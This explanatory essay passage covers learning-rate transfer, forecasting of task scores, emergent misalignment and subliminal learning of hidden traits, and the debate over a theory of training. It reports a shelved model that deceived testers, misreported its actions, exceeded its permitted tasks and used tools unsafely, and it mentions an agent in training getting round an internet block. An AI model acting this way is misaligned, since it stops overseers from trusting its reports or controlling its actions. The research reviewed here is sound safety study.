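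With Adam, weight decay eventually balances the growth of the weights. Each update then changes them by a fraction proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. If a layer becomes four times as wide, μP divides η by 4, which halves the relative update if λ is unchanged. Multiplying λ by 4 as well keeps the relative update the same, and learning rates transferred well in this version. Kosson and colleagues reproduced most of the benefit of μP by raising the learning rate more gradually at the start of training.

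Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites work finding that the method helps mainly early in training unless weight decay is also adjusted. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) proposes transferring an effective learning rate that depends on both the learning rate and weight decay. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the first formal proof that learning rates transfer across widths dates from 2026 and covers linear networks. By then, developers had used the method for several years on models with billions of weights, and it worked partly for a different reason than the one that motivated it.

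### Scores on particular tasks

Users can't tell from a forecast of the loss whether a model will answer their questions correctly. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities, where models score near chance on a task until they reach a certain size and then improve. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that how sudden the improvement looks can depend on the choice of metric.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the tokens are independent, the score is the tenth power of the accuracy per token:

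| Accuracy per token | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |

An increase in accuracy per token from 50% to 70% barely changes the score in the right-hand column, while an increase from 80% to 95% looks like a sudden new ability. The logarithm of the score has no such jump, because it is ten times the logarithm of the accuracy per token.

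OpenAI used a logarithm of this kind to forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Before training ended, it registered predictions of the average log pass rate, based on models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published prediction, for the third-easiest group, was very accurate. The others were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 performed worse than forecast on the easiest group. The method requires the smaller models to solve each problem at least occasionally, so it can't forecast an ability that those models lack entirely.

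A trend can even reverse. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did much better. Anyone extending the earlier trend would have predicted a further decline.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later work in which some abilities still appeared abruptly after a change of metric. It also counts how often scores follow a predictable curve, using an earlier study that tested language models of many sizes on 46 tasks. On 18 of these tasks (39%), the score improved smoothly as the loss fell, in the form that scaling laws assume. On the other 28, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much to fit a curve or showed no trend.

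These patterns also depended on the experimental set-up. Ten of the tasks appeared in a second study, and Lourie and colleagues show three whose curves looked different there. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, rose and fell in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second, which used a different number of answer choices and differed in other ways. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. In another comparison, changing only the text used to measure the loss changed which of two training sets seemed better.

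The 39% figure comes from one collection of models and tasks, so it isn't an estimate for all tasks. Lourie and colleagues say that better methods may make task scores easier to predict. But *Small-Scale Experiments* still cites the figure in 2026, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* still describes reliable forecasts of task scores as an open problem.

Among models trained on the same data, those with the same loss generally seem to have the same abilities, whatever their size or architecture. Researchers can therefore compare designs by their loss alone, but they can't use this pattern to predict what a model will be able to do at a loss that no model has yet reached. Forecasting a larger model's abilities usually requires such a prediction.

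### Narrow training with broad effects

All these forecasts concern quantities that someone had already chosen to measure. Betley and colleagues reported a different kind of result in 2025. They fine-tuned finished language models, meaning they trained them further, on a smaller data set of programming requests and answers whose code had security flaws.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that models trained to write insecure code also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model. Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code presented as educational. Neither control produced the effect, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it, and the apparent purpose of the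 code mattered.

The training examples do not determine this outcome, because they are consistent both with a model that writes flawed code but is otherwise unchanged and with one that has become harmful in general. The small ReLU network's training data also left its output for −1 undetermined, but we could calculate that output from the starting weights, which nobody can do for a language model.

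Later experiments found the effect with other data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three fine-tuned models on 168 questions outside their training topics, with eight answers to each:

| Fine-tuning topic | Misaligned answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 360 of 1,344 | 26.8% |
| Finance | 464 of 1,344 | 34.5% |
| Sports | 367 of 1,344 | 27.3% |

These rates are specific to the models and questions tested, and they do not come from a repeat of the insecure-code experiment. Although the effect was clear, most answers were not misaligned, so a tester who asked only one question would probably have missed it.

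The researchers also compared the probabilities each model assigned to a fixed misaligned answer and a fixed aligned one. All three models had shifted towards the misaligned answer in nine of ten held-out pairs. This evidence is weaker for the finance and sports models because the answers came from the medical model.

The details of training can change such results. *How to train your model organism* (2026) discusses models that researchers train to have a fault so they can study it. It cites a finding that conclusions about these models' inner workings depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained them.

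### Preferences passed on through numbers

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the training data contain no visible sign of what the model will learn. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A language model, the teacher, is instructed to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes every reply that contains anything except numbers. A second copy of the model, the student, trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction. The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

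Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but in the open model Qwen2.5-7B they found it only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. The transfer failed when the teacher and student started from different weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers also eliminated the transfer.

They reproduced the effect in a much simpler network, which classifies handwritten digits. It has one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs that have no meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns to match only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise, so it never sees a digit or a label.

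Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this with 100 random seeds. The students classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Individual students ranged from 26% to 76%, so an experimenter who used a single seed could have reported a weak effect or a strong one.

### One small step from shared weights

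Cloud and colleagues proved that this must happen to some extent if teacher and student start from the same weights and each takes one sufficiently small step of gradient descent. When the student minimises squared error, the main argument takes a few lines. Let p₀ be the shared starting weights and L the loss on the teacher's task. The teacher's step changes its weights by

Δ = −η_T ∇L(p₀)

where η_T is its learning rate. Now the student tries to match the teacher's outputs on some other input. Let J be the matrix of slopes of those outputs with respect to the weights, at p₀. The teacher's outputs have changed by about JΔ, so this is the difference the student has to remove. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the student's weights by

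δ = η JᵀJΔ

The dot product of the two changes is

Δ·δ = η |JΔ|²

which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves against the direction in which the teacher moved. Because Δ points down the slope of L, the student's loss on the teacher's task changes by about −(η/η_T)|JΔ|². It falls unless JΔ is zero, which means that the teacher's step did not affect its outputs on the student's input. Nothing in the argument requires that input to have any connection with the teacher's task.

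A network with three weights shows the effect. For an input x, it has a task output a·w·x and an extra output b·w·x, which share the weight w. A teacher that starts with w = 1, a = 1 and b = 0.5 is trained to double its input. After one step on the input 1 with a learning rate of 0.1, w and a are both 1.1. The extra output for that input has risen from 0.5 to 0.55, although it had no target.

The student takes one step towards 0.55 on the extra output:

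| Student's starting b | New w | Task output before | Task output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, as in the teacher | 1.0025 | 1 | 1.0025 |
| −0.5 | 0.9475 | 1 | 0.9475 |

The first student has moved slightly towards the correct answer of 2, although it received no information about doubling. The second has moved away from 2, because w must shrink to raise its extra output. With different starting weights, the two networks' slopes no longer match, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

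### Findings inside and outside the theorem

The digit experiment is close to the theorem, but its networks take many steps. After the first step, the student's slopes are no longer those at the shared starting point, so later steps could undo the gain. Kitkana and Arora found that the student's updates pointed towards better digit classification on 78% of steps, though only very slightly, as the average cosine between the two gradients was 0.0075. When the researchers removed this small component from every update, the students' accuracy fell to 10%, but the students still matched the extra outputs as well as before. The theorem's mechanism therefore accounts for the effect in this experiment, even though the theorem doesn't cover the whole run.

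Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive a similar result in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* for networks whose two sets of outputs share all but the last layer. Their formula also shows why the number of extra outputs matters. With three, each noise image can convey the teacher's change along at most three directions. Their experiments confirmed that the number of extra outputs affects how much the student learns.

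The language-model experiments match the theorem's setting less closely. In the version where the teacher is instructed to love cats, its weights don't change, so Δ is zero and the theorem implies nothing about the student. The student also learns from sampled numbers instead of the teacher's full outputs.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends on how the student is trained. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. LoRA keeps the original weight matrices fixed and adds to each the product of two narrow matrices, whose shared width limits the rank of the change. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at all. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, and they conclude that it is an artefact of LoRA. They couldn't check this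 for GPT-4.1, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains models.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) disagree in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They observed transfer in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, under full fine-tuning with plain stochastic gradient descent. They also trained many pairs of teachers and students that differed in known ways, and counted the students that preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did.

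| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

All these counts are well above chance. Shared starting weights are enough for the one-step theorem to hold, but subliminal learning can also occur without them. Sharing them makes the effect much stronger in Pythia, but in a second family of models, OLMo, different models that shared starting weights showed no such advantage.

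Part of the signal may simply be how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues generated new lists that roughly matched the number frequencies in the teacher's lists, but in an order that carried no information. These lists preserved 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. The Pythia result is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that shuffling destroys the effect. The difference may be due to the models, since the earlier experiments used ones already trained to follow instructions.

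### A model shelved after testing

GPT-6.1 Astra is a clear recent case of a model whose developers learned about its behaviour by testing it. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor. It did not always report its actions accurately, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first.

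Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes used external tools when this was unsafe. It had improved in another respect, since it was less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off, and persistence may be hard to separate from a tendency to carry on without permission. (An incident on 20 September, in which an agent in training got round a block on internet access, involved a different model.)

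In 2023, OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts of various capabilities before training large models. Neither Rai nor Mint mentions a forecast of this behaviour. They don't give failure rates, the number of tests or any details of the training, so outsiders can't tell how common the behaviour was or what caused it. People outside the company also don't know whether a second training run with different random numbers would have had the same faults.

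The tests worked as intended, but a model that passes such tests may still fail elsewhere. Suppose a model gives 1,344 answers, the same number as each model gave in the misalignment experiment, and none is harmful. If the answers are independent, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.22%, which allows up to about 22,000 harmful answers in ten million. Eight answers to the same question are not really independent, so the true limit is higher.

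This calculation also assumes that users ask the same kinds of question as the testers. Small differences can matter a lot, as Nief and colleagues found when they trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model that loved wolves. The training included Qwen's usual opening instruction, two sentences that give the model's name and describe it as a helpful assistant. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that instruction in place and in 12.9% without it, close to the original model's 8.9%. A tester who left out the instruction could have asked thousands of questions and concluded that the training had done almost nothing.

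## The dispute over a general theory of training

Developers can often forecast a language model's loss without knowing why the forecasting formula works. In April 2026, Simon and 13 colleagues argued that a mathematical theory will eventually explain such regularities. They call it learning mechanics, after the branches of physics that study motion, because training moves a network through the space of its possible weights.

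### The case for a mechanics of learning

A general theory of training would predict averages and other large-scale quantities and leave out most of the detail. Its proponents point out that a map at the full resolution of the world would be as big as the world. They want to start from the equations of training, make predictions that experiments can check, and state where the theory stops applying. They expect it to fail for many small or specially constructed networks.

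They are optimistic partly because nothing in the training process is hidden, so the obstacle is complexity. *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic response by a researcher in the field, contrasts this with physics. Physicists found Newton's laws long before relativity, even though Newton's laws are a limiting case of relativity. With neural networks, we already have the fundamental equations but lack the simpler laws that follow from them.

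Simon and colleagues offer five lines of evidence that such laws exist, each with a counterpart in physics:

| Evidence | Example from neural networks | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Models with exact solutions | Deep linear networks | The hydrogen atom |
| Limits that simplify the equations | Infinite width | A gas with infinitely many particles |
| Simple empirical laws | Scaling laws, sharpness near 2/η | Kepler's laws |
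| Training settings with separate, calculable effects | Adjusting the learning rate for width | The Reynolds number, which shows whether a flow will be turbulent |
| Behaviour common to different networks | Similar internal features | Different materials that behave alike near a phase transition |

Two diffusion models, which generate pictures from random noise, can produce nearly identical pictures from the same noise even if one is a transformer and the other a convolutional network. The internal values of language models also become more like those of vision models as the language models improve. If very different networks end up alike, the explanation probably doesn't depend on the details in which they differ. But Simon and colleagues also cite a finding that this apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

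Another regularity, neural collapse, has an exact geometric form. Late in the training of a classifier, the last hidden layer's responses to images of each class cluster tightly around their average, and the class averages are equally far apart. With three classes, the averages form an equilateral triangle. With ten, the cosine of the angle between any two, measured from their common centre, is −1/9. Theorists later derived this arrangement for cross-entropy loss with a small penalty on the weights.

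### Slow progress and small models

One objection is that capable researchers have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that many more people now work on the problem, and that experiments let them test ideas quickly. Other major sciences also took decades to develop. This is a fair answer to the claim that a theory is impossible, but it could also apply to a search that was going to fail.

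They list ten open problems that they expect a theory to be able to solve within a decade, which gives critics something firmer to check. One is to calculate the exponent of a scaling law without fitting it to trained models. *thoughts on learning mechanics* explains that this would be a good test because the exponent is a single number that depends on the data, the architecture and the training method together.

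Critics also object that the solved models are far simpler than language models. Simon and colleagues accept that a theory of language models will take considerable time, but expect theories of smaller parts of training to be useful before then. Some results from the solved models carry over. For example, the conserved quantity a² − b² of two-layer linear networks has a counterpart for every ReLU neuron. If w is the neuron's list of incoming weights and v its outgoing weight, then under the earlier training equations |w|² and v² change at the same rate, so |w|² − v² stays constant. This holds for any data, but it gives only one fixed number per neuron.

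*Quick Paper Review*, a critical forum post, finds the case for some theory stronger than the case for a broad or useful one. The reviewer says the field has mostly explained phenomena that people already knew about. The main exception is μP, the method for carrying a learning rate from a narrow network to a wide one, but the reviewer argues that even this could have come from experiments or a toy model. Engineers also told the reviewer that such theories had not helped them with language models.

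Simon gives a different account. In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that supports his research, he says that developers used the method a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that it has since become part of how they think about scaling. Neither side provides records that would show which account is right. Either way, the later findings about weight decay make μP a mixed example of a successful theory.

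The reviewer soon became more favourable. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* traces μP to earlier calculations of how signals pass through wide random networks. The reviewer had thought μP was one person's isolated success, but now credits a research tradition whose results built on one another and whose predictions were confirmed in practice. The post still describes the stronger kind of theory as far from established. Such a theory would explain why training generalises, why particular architectures work and which features a network learns.

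Simon and colleagues also consider the objection that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. They think people will work alongside AI for some time, and that human oversight will require a theory people can understand. This is a reason to want a theory, but it isn't evidence about whether one exists.

### Physics, biology and psychology

Most people care more about what a model does than about its loss. Simon and colleagues respond by dividing the study of networks into three levels:

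- Physics, their own subject, covers the training process and its measurable averages.
- Biology is mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the features and algorithms inside a trained network.
- Psychology covers a model's capabilities, personality and goals.

They place physics furthest from psychology, with biology connecting the two. In the Imbue interview, Simon says that it would be very difficult to explain thought from quantum physics alone, but that without atomic physics it would be impossible to explain why neurons fire.

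The analogy makes a good case for studying all three levels, but it does not show that progress in physics will lead to predictions of behaviour. Suppose further training lowers the probability that a model gives to the right token from 0.9 to 0.1, but only for one token in a million. Its average loss rises by ln 9 / 1,000,000, or about 0.000002, which is too small to distinguish from the error of a scaling law. But if the model uses those tokens to refuse dangerous requests, its behaviour has changed in an important way. A theory could therefore predict the whole loss curve to five decimal places and miss this change. Neural collapse has the same limitation, because we cannot predict from the geometry of the clusters which new images will land in the wrong one.

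*Quick Paper Review* goes further and says that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithm in any particular network, and so can't serve as a rigorous tool for auditing one. That claim seems too strong. Simon and colleagues want to describe internal features and final weights, and theorists have used the training equations to derive the waves that simplified networks rely on for modular addition. But the derivation required an exact description of the task.

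In the comments on *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, another post by the same reviewer, a reader compared the field to physics before the Second World War. None of the tools physicists had then fully explained the Sun, but continued work on them led to theories that did. The reviewer answered that academic theorists had lowered their ambitions so far that the result was uninteresting, and that physicists at the time already knew what the Sun was made of and how it produced its energy. Scaling laws are more like the statistical relation between a star's mass and its brightness. The reviewer's point about the Sun is more convincing, because researchers have a comparable account of the mechanism for only a few small networks, such as the one for modular addition.

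### The missing theory of data

Some critics think theorists should study data instead of networks. The random-label experiment supports them, since no theory that ignores the data can predict how well a network will generalise.

Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of data is necessary, but say we also need a theory of how networks learn from it. They hope that a small set of statistics of the data determines what a network learns, much as two correlation matrices determine the training of a two-layer linear network from given starting weights. They list some regularities that might contribute, such as Zipf's law, which says that the second most common word in a language appears about half as often as the most common, and the tenth about a tenth as often. But shuffling all the words in a library would remove any grammar or facts for a model to learn, and Zipf's law would still hold exactly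 as well as before.

*thoughts on learning mechanics* says that no existing theory of data is satisfying. The closest its author knows of is the single-index model, in which the target is g(u·x). The input x may contain thousands of numbers, but only its component along one direction u matters, and a function g turns that component into the target. Theorists can work out how the shape of g affects how hard it is to find u. Nobody has found a comparable description of next-word prediction.

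One commenter on *Quick Paper Review* argued that theories of learning are now sophisticated, so their failure to connect with the best language models suggests that the missing complexity is in the data. The reviewer replied that generalisation must also depend on the learner, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data, and asked why anyone should assume that an adequate explanation exists.

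Simon and colleagues are right that a theory of training and a theory of data are both necessary, but this is a significant concession. Without a theory of data, a theory of training can relate one measurement to another, such as the sharpness to the learning rate, but it can't predict what a language model will learn from its training text.

### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram's argument gives a reason to think that no adequate explanation exists. It is not among the objections that Simon and colleagues answer.

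Training changes a network in small steps that lower the loss, whether or not anyone can explain how the result works, whereas an engineer normally builds a machine from parts with known functions. Wolfram compares training with biological evolution and connects both to computational irreducibility. Simple programs can produce a huge variety of complicated behaviour, and training finds some that happens to do the job. This variety helps training succeed by providing many possible solutions. But because training selects only for results, nothing in the process favours a solution with a short explanation. In its description of the essay's book edition, Wolfram's company calls this "sampling complexity" and says that the field may never produce a simple unifying theory.

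Irreducible systems can still have predictable averages, which weakens the argument against learning mechanics. Wolfram himself writes in *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024) that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", and that science usually concentrates on these. Scaling laws and the behaviour of sharpness may be such pockets. It is not yet known whether any of these pockets would let us predict how a particular model will behave.

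*thoughts on learning mechanics* takes the similarity between differently trained networks as a sign that their complexity is not irreducible. But the similarity shows only that some properties don't depend on the details of training. Many gases obey the same law relating pressure, volume and temperature, for example, but no one can use it to find where a given molecule will be.

Wolfram's argument is a more serious problem for the biology of networks. The modular-addition transformer had a short explanation, so training doesn't always produce something inexplicable. But addition has a compact mathematical structure, which recognising everyday objects may lack.

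### Are trained networks nearly linear inside?

Beren Millidge is much more hopeful in *DL models are secretly linear* (2023), which suggests that trained networks represent most concepts as directions in the space of their internal values. The network as a whole is still nonlinear, because it uses one nonlinear process to turn the input into a list of internal values and another to turn this list into an output. In between, however, one could add and scale concepts like ordinary vectors. If d were the direction for sunglasses in a network that generates faces, adding d to the internal values for a face would put sunglasses on it.

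Experiments with image generators have found directions of this kind, including one for sunglasses. Millidge also points out that researchers can often detect a concept with a linear function of the internal values, remove it by erasing a few directions, and get a working model by averaging the weights of related models. If the hypothesis is right, fairly simple linear methods could help a great deal in understanding and controlling networks.

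In the discussion under *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, the forum version of the post, a commenter listed three pieces of counter-evidence:

- Some information about a concept is nonlinear. Methods that erase it from the view of one type of nonlinear detector can leave it visible to another.
- The neural tangent kernel of a realistic network keeps changing during training, and no fixed kernel taken from the network matches how fast its error falls with more data.
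- Language models that solve a task by different mechanisms often lie in separate low-loss regions of weight space.

The finding about erasure is the most direct challenge, since it concerns how networks represent concepts internally. The kernel result is evidence against a different property, that a network is linear in its weights. Millidge had mentioned the kernel as one possible reason for linear features, and agreed that this explanation was wrong in its specifics. Millidge also suggested that many of the separate regions might join up after accounting for symmetries, such as swapping two neurons, but had not yet read the paper. Overall, Millidge estimated that features are perhaps "90% linear", but called this figure completely uncalibrated.

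The methods used to look for linearity may also bias the evidence for it. Suppose a network stores two values, a and b, each equal to 1 or −1, and uses their product to make a decision. If all four combinations are equally common, detecting the product is the XOR task again, so a linear detector would do no better than guessing. Millidge recognises this risk, and adds that training a model to look safe to linear tools might push dangerous behaviour into nonlinear features.

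*Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (2024) measures how closely a linear transformation can approximate different parts of a language model. The approximation is quite close for some parts, especially after fine-tuning. But a transformer layer adds its result to its input, so a high score can mean that the layer changes little, even if the change is highly nonlinear. For example, if the addition is a tenth as long as the input and at right angles to it, copying the input accounts for 99% of the output's squared length.

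In a later post, *learning linear representations through implicit subspace selection* (2023), Millidge proposes that gradient descent is too weak an optimiser to find representations much more complicated than smooth, nearly linear ones. This is almost the opposite of Wolfram's picture, in which training draws on whatever complexity is available. Simon and colleagues treat the idea that features are directions as an assumption. They argue that learning mechanics should test it and, where it holds, derive it from the data and the training process. Even if this succeeded completely, knowing the direction for a concept would not tell us when the network will use it.
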